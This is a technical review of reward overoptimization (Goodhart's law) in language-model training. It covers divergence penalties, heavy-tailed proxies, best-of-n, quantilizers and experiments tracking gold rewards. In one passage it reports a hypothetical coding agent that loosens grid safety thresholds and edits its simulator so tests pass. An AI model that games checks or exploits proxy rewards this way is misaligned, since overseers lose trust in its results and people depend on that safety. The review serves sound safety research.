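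Kwa and colleagues are more pessimistic about caps. They imagine a model that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Under a fixed cap, improving quality leaves less divergence for exploits. In the Pareto example, a cap of 0.15 nats would let the model score above 1,000,000 on about 0.43% of its outputs, raising the average score by about 6,400. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, using the same 0.15 nats to improve it would raise the average by at most 0.55. An optimizer that could find the exploits would therefore use almost none of the permitted divergence to improve its ordinary answers.

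### Independent light-tailed error

Theorem 4 gives the favourable case. It assumes that the goal and the error are light-tailed, that the goal has no upper limit, and that the proxy's distribution is continuous. Under these conditions, the goal's average under the best penalized policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The formal statement doesn't mention independence, but Kwa and colleagues say in their discussion the theorem requires the error to be independent of the goal.

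Independence helps because the reweighting factor splits into a part for the goal and a part for the error. Since U = V + e, exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(e/β). If V and e are independent under the base policy, they stay independent after the reweighting, and V has the same distribution as if training had optimized it directly with the same β. The error's only effect is to use up some of the divergence. For example, if goal and error are both normal with variance 1, a divergence of 8 nats raises the goal by 2.8, while optimizing the goal directly would have raised it by 4.

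A small change to the example about detail shows that the statement is false without independence. Let the goal be u − u²/20 + w, where w is normal noise independent of u, and let the proxy still be u. The goal now has no upper limit, and both it and the error are light-tailed. But optimizing u doesn't affect w, so the average goal follows the same path as in the table, peaking at 32 nats and then falling without limit.

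Exponential tails also count as light under the paper's definition, but if the error is exponential with mean 1, the average of exp(e/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less. There is then no best policy to follow as β goes to zero. This problem doesn't arise for errors with thinner tails, such as normally distributed errors.

Later theoretical work has not resolved the heavy-tailed case. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for KL-penalized learning with an imperfect model of the reward, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy-tailed settings for future work.

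### Rényi and chi-squared divergence

KL is lenient towards huge increases in rare outputs because it averages the logarithms of the likelihood ratios π(y)/π₀(y). The *Rényi divergence of order 2* reverses these steps. It averages the ratios themselves over the new policy's outputs and then takes the logarithm, so a single enormous ratio can dominate. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the same average minus 1, which makes the order-2 Rényi divergence equal to ln(1 + χ²). For a general order α above 1, the formula is

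D_α(π ‖ π₀) = ln( Σ π(y)^α · π₀(y)^(1−α) ) / (α − 1).

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL, and as α grows it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

In the table, each policy raises the average of the Pareto proxy by 15.

| Scores made more likely | New probability | KL (nats) | Order-2 Rényi (nats) | Largest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 11.5 | 10⁷ |
| Above 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 | 10¹³ |
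| Above 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001% | 0.0000004 | 25.3 | 10¹⁹ |

Under KL, the most extreme policy is the cheapest, while under the Rényi divergence it is the most expensive.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) derives the best policy under a cap on Rényi divergence. With order 2, this policy multiplies each output's probability by a number proportional to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and gives zero probability to outputs below the threshold. An output 1,000 points above the threshold gets a multiplier 100 times as large as one 10 points above it. Under exponential reweighting with β = 1, the multiplier would be exp(990) times as large.

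Their main theorem for RLHF concerns proxies whose tails are at most as heavy as exp(−(x/K)^θ). A θ of 2 corresponds to normal-like tails and a θ below 1 allows heavy ones. For such proxies, the average score can exceed its value under the base policy by at most a multiple of

2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2,

where c depends on α and θ. A fixed Rényi cap therefore rules out unlimited growth in the proxy.

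A power law has a heavier tail than any distribution in this family, so the theorem doesn't cover the Pareto example. A simpler inequality covers it, because this proxy has a finite standard deviation σ of about 0.87. The change in the proxy's average can't exceed σ · √χ². If χ² is 1 (an order-2 Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats), the proxy's average can rise by at most 0.87.

The theorem by Zhang and colleagues limits only how far the proxy can rise. This removes one route to failure, unlimited growth of the proxy, but the goal can still fall while the proxy stays within the bound. In the example about detail, the policy at the turning point has an order-2 Rényi divergence of 64 nats instead of 32. If a cap on this divergence is loose enough that optimization pushes the average of u past 18, the goal still ends up below its starting value. Zhang and colleagues also tested Rényi penalties in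 training runs and tracked a stand-in for the goal.

### A guarantee for the goal itself

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that does cover the goal. Let r be the correlation between proxy and goal under the base policy, and write ΔU and ΔV for the changes in their averages, each measured in standard deviations under the base policy. Then

ΔV ≥ (1/r) · (ΔU − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

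We can split the proxy into a part that follows the goal and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. In the worst case, the new policy raises only the remainder, and χ² limits how much that can raise the proxy. If the proxy has risen by more than this limit, the goal must have risen too.

In the example about detail, the correlation is 0.996. For the reweighted policies in the table, the bound guarantees that the goal has improved up to a KL divergence of about 3.4 nats. The goal keeps rising until 32 nats, so the guarantee is very cautious. But it requires knowing only the correlation under the base policy, not the formula for V or the location of the turning point. A developer would need to estimate that correlation by measuring the goal on some ordinary outputs.

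Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee any gain from optimizing the right-hand side. If the developer can't raise the right-hand side above zero, the safe choice is to keep the base policy.

They also argue that, for systems that act over many steps, developers should compare the situations a policy leads to with those the base policy leads to, and not only compare individual actions. In their simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step because the proxy counts the cost of insulin. Each action looks normal, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one answer, the two comparisons are equivalent. Kwa and colleagues note that comparing situations doesn't fix the weakness of KL, which penalizes rare extreme situations as little as rare extreme outputs.

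### Quantilizers and best-of-n

The strictest of these limits caps the likelihood ratio. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced a proposal of this kind by the institute's Jessica Taylor, who called it a *quantilizer*. A quantilizer ranks the actions that a base policy might take by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring action. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base policy.

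This cap limits expected harm even when we don't know which actions are harmful. Suppose the base policy causes a disaster once in a million actions, and each disaster loses 1,000 points, for an expected loss of 0.001 points per action. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% has an expected loss of at most 0.1, even if every disaster receives a top score. In the Pareto example, the same quantilizer raises the average score from 1.5 to about 7, the highest average possible with a ratio cap of 100.

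The cap also limits benefits, since a quantilizer can't make an excellent action more than 1/q times as likely. A small q weakens the protection. A quantilizer performs the kind of selection described by the theorems on selection, with q as the fraction kept, so too small a q can ruin the goal, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of dependent errors. The developer again needs some idea of where the turning point is.

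Best-of-n has a ratio cap built in, because drawing n outputs can't make any of them more than n times as likely. The shortcut formula for its KL divergence is easy to derive if every score is different. Rank each output by the fraction of base outputs that score below it. The rank r of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, while the highest rank among n draws has density n · rⁿ⁻¹. The divergence between these two distributions is

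∫₀¹ n rⁿ⁻¹ · ln(n rⁿ⁻¹) dr = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Mroueh shows that this is exact when scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score, and that it remains an upper bound under weaker assumptions than Beirami and colleagues used.

For n = 1,000, the formula gives a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. The order-2 Rényi divergence is close to this, at most 6.2, because best-of-1,000 makes no output more than 1,000 times as likely. Best-of-1,000 raises the average of the Pareto proxy by about 12, whereas the policy that targeted scores above 1,000 raised it by 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Best-of-n therefore can't exploit the small KL penalty for making rare outputs much more likely. It also reaches distant turning points slowly. Getting to 32 nats would take about 2 × 10¹⁴ draws, so an experiment with best-of-n might never reach a failure that reinforcement learning could.

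Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart for the heavy tails they study, because the proxy's average grows no faster than (ln n)^(1/θ). This bound again applies only to the proxy. Because best-of-n selects for high proxy scores, it can still erase all gains in the goal when errors are independent and heavy-tailed.

### Bounded rewards

Developers can also remove the heavy tail from the reward. If they clip the Pareto scores at 10, all scores lie between 1 and 10. A bound Mroueh gives for bounded rewards then implies that a KL divergence of 0.15 nats can raise the average score by at most about 2.5 points. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who train systems to play Atari games routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1.

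Clipping removes information about extreme outcomes, which is harmless only if those outcomes don't matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a system that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a system with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a huge gain to a moderate one or to avoid a ruinous loss more than a moderate one.

The effect of a bound also depends on what the developer bounds. Clipping each output's score removes the incentive to seek extreme scores. Kwa and colleagues consider instead applying a bounded function to the policy's average score while still penalizing KL divergence. If the proxy is heavy-tailed, rare exploits can bring that function close to its maximum with almost no divergence, and nearly optimal policies then achieve the goal only about as well as the starting policy did.

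For a proxy with a peak, the right limit again depends on the turning point. In the example about detail, if the developer clips u at 10, even unlimited optimization leaves answers only slightly above 10, with a goal value close to the maximum of 5. Clipping at 18 would let the goal value fall to about 1.75.

### The exact gain from optimization

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace Mroueh's upper bound with an exact formula. If π* is the best policy under a penalty β, its average score exceeds the base policy's by

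β · ( D(π* ‖ π₀) + D(π₀ ‖ π*) ).

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*, which adds the KL in both directions. For a normal proxy, both terms are equal, and the formula gives the same σ · √(2D) as Mroueh's bound. For other distributions, it can give a smaller value. The formula requires a best policy to exist, so it doesn't apply to a Pareto proxy.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive a version that works for any quantity, including the goal:

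E_π*[V] − E_π₀[V] = Cov( V, exp(U/β)/Z ),

where the covariance is taken over the base policy's outputs. In principle, a developer could use it to predict the effect of training before doing any, by scoring a sample of base outputs for both proxy and goal. They estimated reward gains this way, typically with fewer than a thousand samples per query. They then compared the theoretical limit with real methods on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the limit at every divergence, while the two reinforcement-learning algorithms they tested, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

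The estimates need more samples as β gets smaller, so the method cannot reveal a distant turning point. Predicting the goal at 32 nats in the example about detail would require sampling answers with u near 10, which the base policy produces less than once in 10¹⁵ tries.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the goal at the same β. They show that the difference depends on exp(e/β) and conclude that the damage from errors grows as the penalty shrinks. This is often true, but it doesn't always follow from the formula. If the error is independent of the goal, the difference is zero at every β, as the explanation of Theorem 4 shows.

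If reward models' scores are bounded and correct on average, averaging n models provably brings the goal's value towards what perfect scores would have produced, leaving a gap proportional to 1/√n. Averaging wouldn't help with errors that all the models share, such as those from fitting a straight line to a curve.

### When limited optimization of a poor proxy helps

When β is large, the penalty keeps the policy close to the base, and by the covariance formula the goal changes by approximately Cov(U, V)/β. If the proxy is light-tailed, the first small amount of optimization therefore improves the goal whenever proxy and goal are positively correlated under the base policy.

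*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a related result for proxies that contain very little information about the goal. The result concerns a capable agent that knows how its environment works and maximizes a proxy that depends only on outcomes. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an electricity grid. Its proxy counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds and then edits the simulator to make the tests pass.

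Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a safe proxy must contain about the designer's preferences:

(1/p) · ( v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)) ).

Here v is the average true reward that counts as safe, and w is slightly above the average true reward from optimizing an unrelated objective. The number p is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the outcome where this chance is highest. If v is 0.5, w is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

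The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. Real reward models learn general patterns, however, which could greatly reduce the number of bits required. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same value and argue that the number would still be prohibitive, but their argument depends on how hard it is to reach each group.

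Goldilocks' Law is a result about limited optimization. Its baseline is a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. Suppose several such policies are equally good on average but sometimes differ in how well they turn out. Then, however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some KL penalty, leads the agent to do better than the baseline. The theorem doesn't imply that every proxy with so little information would help, and it gives no way to calculate the right penalty for a proxy the designer already has.

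## Controlled experiments that track the goal while a proxy is optimized

Developers can find the turning point of a particular reward model, which none of the theorems on KL limits locates, by measuring the goal repeatedly as the proxy rises. Using human judges for this is expensive, because successive versions of a model differ only slightly and detecting the difference takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a second reward model, and many later experiments use the same design.

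### Gold rewards

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the answer with the higher score, or *gold reward*, as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Then they optimized a language model against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold reward of its answers. The gold reward had determined the proxy's training labels, but the language model never trained on the gold reward directly.

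This design can reveal a gap between the proxy and the gold reward, but not a gap between the gold reward and what people want. If both reward models overrate confident false answers, both scores rise while the answers get worse. Gao and colleagues call the second gap the main limitation of their work and warn that reward models may be too similar to each other for the results to apply to people. A fall in gold reward therefore shows that the proxy has diverged from a better evaluator, but a rise doesn't show that people would be better off. Wahi (2026) recommends in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that every such study state what its independent evaluation measures.

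### The fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and let R be the gain in gold reward since optimization began. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their results:

Best-of-n: R = d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β · ln d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial slope and β determines how sharply the curve bends down. The slope at d is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β). The gain therefore peaks at α²/(4β), when the KL divergence is α²/(4β²). It falls back to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

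The earlier example about detail in answers, with the goal V = u − u²/20, follows the first formula exactly, with α ≈ 1.13 and β = 0.1. The goal peaks at 32 nats and returns to its starting value at 128 nats. A proxy that raises the goal up to a point and then lowers it is therefore enough to produce this curve, although other mechanisms could too.

In the second formula, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues say it probably fails for very small amounts of optimization.

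*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then predicted new results well for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion.

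Reinforcement learning produced a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n at the same proxy score. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods.

Gao et al. ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Adding one did not change the gold reward at any given KL divergence. It only made training settle earlier, much like early stopping, though they suspect this result depends on the training settings.

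Using Manheim and Garrabrant's categories, Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. They give answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy rewards length, and optimization then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps. They have seen optimized models give very long answers where people would prefer short ones. But length could also be a causal failure, if informative answers merely tend to be long and adding length never helped. Gao and colleagues expect this case to resemble regressional Goodhart, with a gold reward that falls short but doesn't decline. Extremal Goodhart is a plausible explanation for the decline, but they did not measure its contribution because they did not isolate length or any other feature.

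Fresh preference data extends the ordinary range, which reduces the β part of the loss but leaves the α part unchanged. Suppose developers split the optimization into k stages, each covering a distance of d/k, and retrain the proxy on fresh preferences between stages. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives an extra gain of β · d · ln k.

### How much optimization the data can support

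Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K nats, no policy can gain more than

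σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, then 600 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.8σ, and 300,000 comparisons support at most 5.2σ. The data become the tighter limit at 7.1 nats in the first case and 13.3 in the second. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%.

The test of the formula used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. The highest gold reward along each curve grew roughly as the square root of ln M, as predicted. For the smallest proxies, plain ln M fitted about equally well, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth.

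The theory behind this formula predicts that gold reward will plateau. It takes the proxy to be each answer's expected gold reward, given the comparisons. Any policy's expected proxy score therefore equals its expected gold reward, so raising one can't lower the other. Optimizing beyond what the data support then neither helps nor hurts. Gold reward can decline only if the proxy extrapolates wrongly from its data, as a straight line fitted to a curve does.

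### Other shapes for best-of-n

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, say that as n increases, the gold reward can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Which one occurs depends on how the average gold reward varies with the proxy score. Wahi gives a simple example of a steady rise. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so best-of-n never does harm.

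Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that rules out more than one turning point for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, but it is too general. Suppose the gold reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward then rises from 0.40 at n = 1 to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and rises again to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The theorem holds if the average gold reward, as a function of the proxy score, also has at most one turning point.

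Finding the best n is easy when the curve has a single peak, but the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, so someone still has to measure the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead modifies best-of-n to penalize answers that are unlikely under the base policy, and proves that performance then never gets worse as n increases. Ordinary best-of-n is optimal by the paper's measure when n is well chosen, but it lacks this guarantee.

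### Small decision problems with a known goal

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues avoided relying on an imperfect gold reward by using problems small enough for the true reward to be known exactly. In a typical problem, an agent moves around a grid and receives a reward that depends on the square it enters. For each problem, they drew two random reward functions, took one as the true reward, and blended it with the other to produce ten proxies whose similarity to the true reward ranged from very high to very low. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure.

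The true reward fell after its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure includes every drop, however small, and depends on the problems and proxies the experimenters chose, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

The explanation is geometric. A policy determines how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The possible combinations of these frequencies form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. The proxy and the true reward each increase at a constant rate in a particular direction across it. The optimizer first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches the polytope's boundary, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

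For example, let the proxy be y and the true reward x + y, so that their directions are 45 degrees apart. The optimizer starts at x = 0, y = 0 and raises y until it reaches a boundary at y = 1, where the true reward is 1. Along the boundary, each further unit of y lowers x by two units. At y = 2 the true reward is back to 0, and it keeps falling until the optimizer reaches another boundary.

In this example, y always counts fully towards the true reward, and the loss comes from what the optimizer gives up to increase y. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender failed in the same way. At first, raising the proxy causes the true reward to increase, and this effect reverses only at the boundary.

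Karwowski and colleagues derived a rule for stopping optimization before the true reward starts to fall. The user supplies an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Optimization stops when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the proxy rises at a rate of 1 before the boundary and 0.45 along it. With θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so the optimizer stops at the boundary. With θ = 20°, the threshold is 0.34, so the optimizer continues along the boundary, which would be safe if the angle really were 20° or less.

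In the experiments, this rule prevented every decline but gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem. The rule stops optimization as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if most of them would have kept rising. If the user underestimates the angle, the rule may not protect the true reward at all.

### A plateau that hides some losses

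In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the increase in a proxy reward was matched by an increase in a gold reward, the average score from two larger reward models. They trained Qwen and Llama language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxy reward models from the same two families. As a check on the gold reward, two judge models from a different family compared pairs of answers, and they agreed with it on about 86% of the pairs.

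If the proxy rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1, half of the proxy's gain is not matched by the gold reward. In one run, this unmatched share grew from 7% after 50 training steps to 39% after 600. Across the four pairings of model and proxy, the final share was between 41% and 66%. Early optimization often produced real improvement, and in one pairing the gold reward had risen more than the proxy at 4 nats.

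The gold reward nevertheless levelled off. By the end of training it had fallen at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, although the policies had moved 112 to 261 nats from the base. Wang and colleagues also didn't see the gold reward rise and then fall in best-of-n with up to 256 samples, which is about 4.5 nats from the base.

They credit the plateau to the KL penalty (β = 0.005), but the evidence is weak. Single runs with stronger penalties lost at most 0.007 standard deviations after the peak. One with a weaker penalty lost 0.067, but that loss is within the range of the standard runs and could be ordinary variation.

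The average gold reward also hides large changes on particular kinds of question. Wang and colleagues asked each model 300 factual questions, and separately asked it about 300 nonexistent things, such as made-up studies, laws and towns.

| Language model | Proxy | Unbacked share of proxy gain | Facts: correct | Facts: no answer | Invents details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
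| Qwen, before training | – | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | – | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 2% | 98% | 30% |

A Llama model trained against the Llama proxy almost stopped answering factual questions and usually explained how to look up the answer instead. Its overall gold reward barely declined from its peak, because few of the prompts used to measure it tested whether the model answered such questions.

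Invented details never improved an answer. Even before training, the gold reward scored them 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations below an honest statement of uncertainty, while the Qwen proxy scored them 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations above it. The Qwen proxy was wrong about this feature even within the feature's ordinary range, so the failure was causal, not extremal. Both proxies also did not detect whether an answer merely agreed with a user's mistaken suggestion, but they gave such answers no bonus, and training did not make them clearly more common.

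Withholding an answer, by contrast, is the right response to a question about a town that doesn't exist, and training against the Llama proxy made invented answers much rarer. But withholding is useless when the model knows the answer. Optimization seems to have extended a helpful behaviour too far, although Wang and colleagues did not test that directly.

Formatting, such as headings and bullet points, changed during training. Wang and colleagues removed it from answers while keeping the words, then scored the answers again. When the Qwen model was trained with the Qwen proxy, formatting added more to the gold score than to the proxy score at step 100. By step 600 the reverse was true, and formatting accounted for 35% of the unbacked gain, which fits extremal Goodhart.

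The evidence on length is less clear. Among answers from before training, longer ones scored higher on the proxies and the gold reward by almost the same amount. Among later answers to the same prompt, longer ones scored higher on every proxy, but their gold reward was only slightly higher for Qwen models and lower for Llama models. The relation between proxy and gold reward had changed, as in extremal Goodhart. However, the shorter answer had the higher gold reward in 55.6% of the original training pairs, so there is little evidence that length itself was ever beneficial.

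Penalizing length didn't solve the problem. After ordinary training against the Qwen proxy, the judges preferred the Qwen model's answers to the ones it gave before training in 66.6% of comparisons. With a length penalty, they did so in only 60.4%. Randomly checking 20% of the training outputs against the gold reward, and penalizing those the proxy had greatly overrated, raised the figure to 71.4%.

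### Making the proxy's tail heavier

The theorems on heavy tails predict that KL penalties can fail where Rényi penalties still work. Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing only the distribution of a proxy's scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy, and used a stronger 1.7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. Before each training step, they raised the absolute value of every score to the power κ and kept its sign. With κ = 8, scores of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.004, 1 and 256. The order of the answers stays the same, so best-of-n would select the same answer for every κ, but the highest scores have far more influence on an average.

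The experiments used κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. Under a KL penalty, when κ was above 1, the gold reward rose and then collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Under Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the gold reward rose and levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the scores instead gave the same pattern.

These results agree with the theory, but both comparisons also changed the effective strength of the penalty. Raising a standard normal score to the eighth power increases its standard deviation from 1 to about 1,400, which makes a penalty with a fixed β much weaker relative to the reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, normally rescales scores within each group of answers, which cancels much of this effect. In the comparison between penalties, the same β imposes a stricter limit with a Rényi divergence of order 2 or more, because that divergence is at least as large as the KL divergence for any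 given policy. Part of the stability might therefore come from weaker optimization.

Zhang and colleagues state that they created the heavy tails artificially, since common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They also ran an adversarial search for meaningless outputs that a reward model scores highly. A separate reward model's scores again rose and then fell under KL penalties, and levelled off under Rényi penalties. Meaningless text did not help at ordinary values. They don't identify which features the language model exploited in the main experiments, so it is unknown whether those failures were extremal or causal.

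### Legal answers that stop answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, used a proxy that adds up an answer's length and its numbers of citations and legal terms, regardless of whether the answer is correct. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal questions and measured the goal by the share of correct answers.

Early in training, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell quickly while the recorded KL divergence stayed tiny:

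| Training step | KL (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | 0.44 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | 0.33 |

If these KL figures describe whole answers, the divergence is too small to explain the full measured drop in accuracy. When two distributions have a KL divergence of D, the probability of any event differs between them by at most √(D/2). The true accuracy at steps 15 and 45 could therefore differ from the base policy's by at most 0.02 and 0.06, and the two steps could differ from each other by at most 0.08. The measured difference was 0.17. Chance may explain part of it, since 0.17 is only 14 questions. The figures may also be per token, which is how GRPO software usually records KL. At the early average length of about 136 tokens, 0.00725 per token would be about one nat per answer, which is large enough to allow a real decline of this size.

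Heavy tails can't be responsible either. Sahoo and Shenk capped each of the three features at three standard deviations, so the proxy is bounded, and accuracy always lies between 0 and 1.

When training ended after 476 steps, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had fallen from 0.50 to 0.07, mainly because the model had stopped answering most questions. The share of responses with a properly formatted "yes" or "no" dropped from 90% to 11%. Of the roughly 35 answers that remained, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but 35 answers are too few to show whether the model's legal reasoning had changed.

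The experimenters cut off every response at 256 tokens, and the answer was supposed to come last. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold. Responses grew to fill the limit, which could have pushed the answer past the cutoff. Sahoo and Shenk say they can't yet distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would settle the question. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

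Length was probably never useful here, since a style score that consisted almost entirely of length was slightly lower for correct answers even before training. To that extent the failure is causal. But the cut-off may have added a change in regime, where extra words that had been merely pointless began to displace the answer. That would explain why accuracy fell so far below its starting value.

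### Collapse and plateau compared

| Experiment | Measure of the goal | What happened to it | Did the exploited feature help at ordinary values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6-billion-parameter reward model | Rose, then fell | Not isolated |
| Karwowski and colleagues | Known exactly | Fell after its peak in 19.3% of experiments | Yes, where the true reward first rose |
| Wang and colleagues | Average of two reward models | Levelled off | Formatting probably; invented details no |
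| Zhang and colleagues, KL | 1.7-billion-parameter reward model | Rose, then fell with heavier tails | Not identified |
| Zhang and colleagues, Rényi | The same reward model | Levelled off | Not identified |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Correct legal answers | Fell far below the start | Probably not |

Distance from the base policy doesn't explain the differences. Wang and colleagues saw a plateau beyond 100 nats, while in Gao and colleagues' experiments best-of-n passed its peak within 10 nats. Zhang and colleagues and Sahoo and Shenk both saw a collapse even with a KL penalty, so a penalty alone isn't enough to prevent one.

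How much the exploited feature harms the goal probably matters more. If a model raises its proxy score by adding headings that readers neither need nor mind, the gold reward stops rising but need not fall. It falls when the feature displaces something valuable, as happens at the boundary of Karwowski and colleagues' polytope or when long legal answers run out of room. The choice of test questions matters too. If Wang and colleagues had measured the goal only by correct answers to factual questions, the Llama model trained against the Llama proxy would have counted as a collapse, from 35% to 2%.

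We also can't tell from a collapse alone whether a failure is extremal. The legal proxy rewarded features that probably never helped, and it produced the largest fall. To distinguish extremal failures from those caused by features that never helped, an experimenter has to change one feature, hold the rest of the answer fixed, and measure the goal, in both ordinary and heavily optimized answers. Wang and colleagues come closest by removing formatting, but they report how this affected the gap between proxy and gold reward, not the gold reward alone.

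## Tests of classifiers and reward models built on causal features

Invented details and overlong legal answers raised a proxy score without helping anyone. One possible remedy is to base the score only on features that cause the goal. Researchers have tried this with rules that people respond to and with reward models.

Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, give a reason to try building models on causal features. They conclude that a model that learns from causally structured data without taking the structure into account ends up with a proxy misaligned with the goal. Their formalism separates three causal structures, each with a goal, a proxy, the features the model learns from and, where needed, hidden variables. One is ordinary confounding, as when hidden talent makes people both program well and contribute to open-source projects. Another is what they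 call "mirror confounding", and the third is a cascading structure adapted from earlier work.

So ignoring causal structure can misalign a proxy, but this doesn't show that respecting the structure keeps the proxy aligned. The running club's members got hurt even though the club knew that training causes fitness.

### When a causal classifier makes no errors

Góis and colleagues study institutions such as a bank deciding whom to lend to. Income affects whether an applicant repays. Education predicts repayment only because a hidden variable, socioeconomic status, affects both. Each applicant gains δ from getting the loan and will spend up to δ changing their features to get it.

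Suppose an applicant with a hidden advantage repays if their income is at least 3, and one without it repays if their income is at least 5. The bank can't tell who will repay when income is between 3 and 5, a region Góis and colleagues call ambiguous. Their solution is to approve only applicants with incomes of 5 or more. If raising income by one unit takes one unit of effort, and applicants will spend at most δ = 2 units to be approved, everyone in the ambiguous region raises their income to 5 and then repays. Applicants below 3 don't find the effort worthwhile, and the bank is right to refuse them because they would have defaulted.

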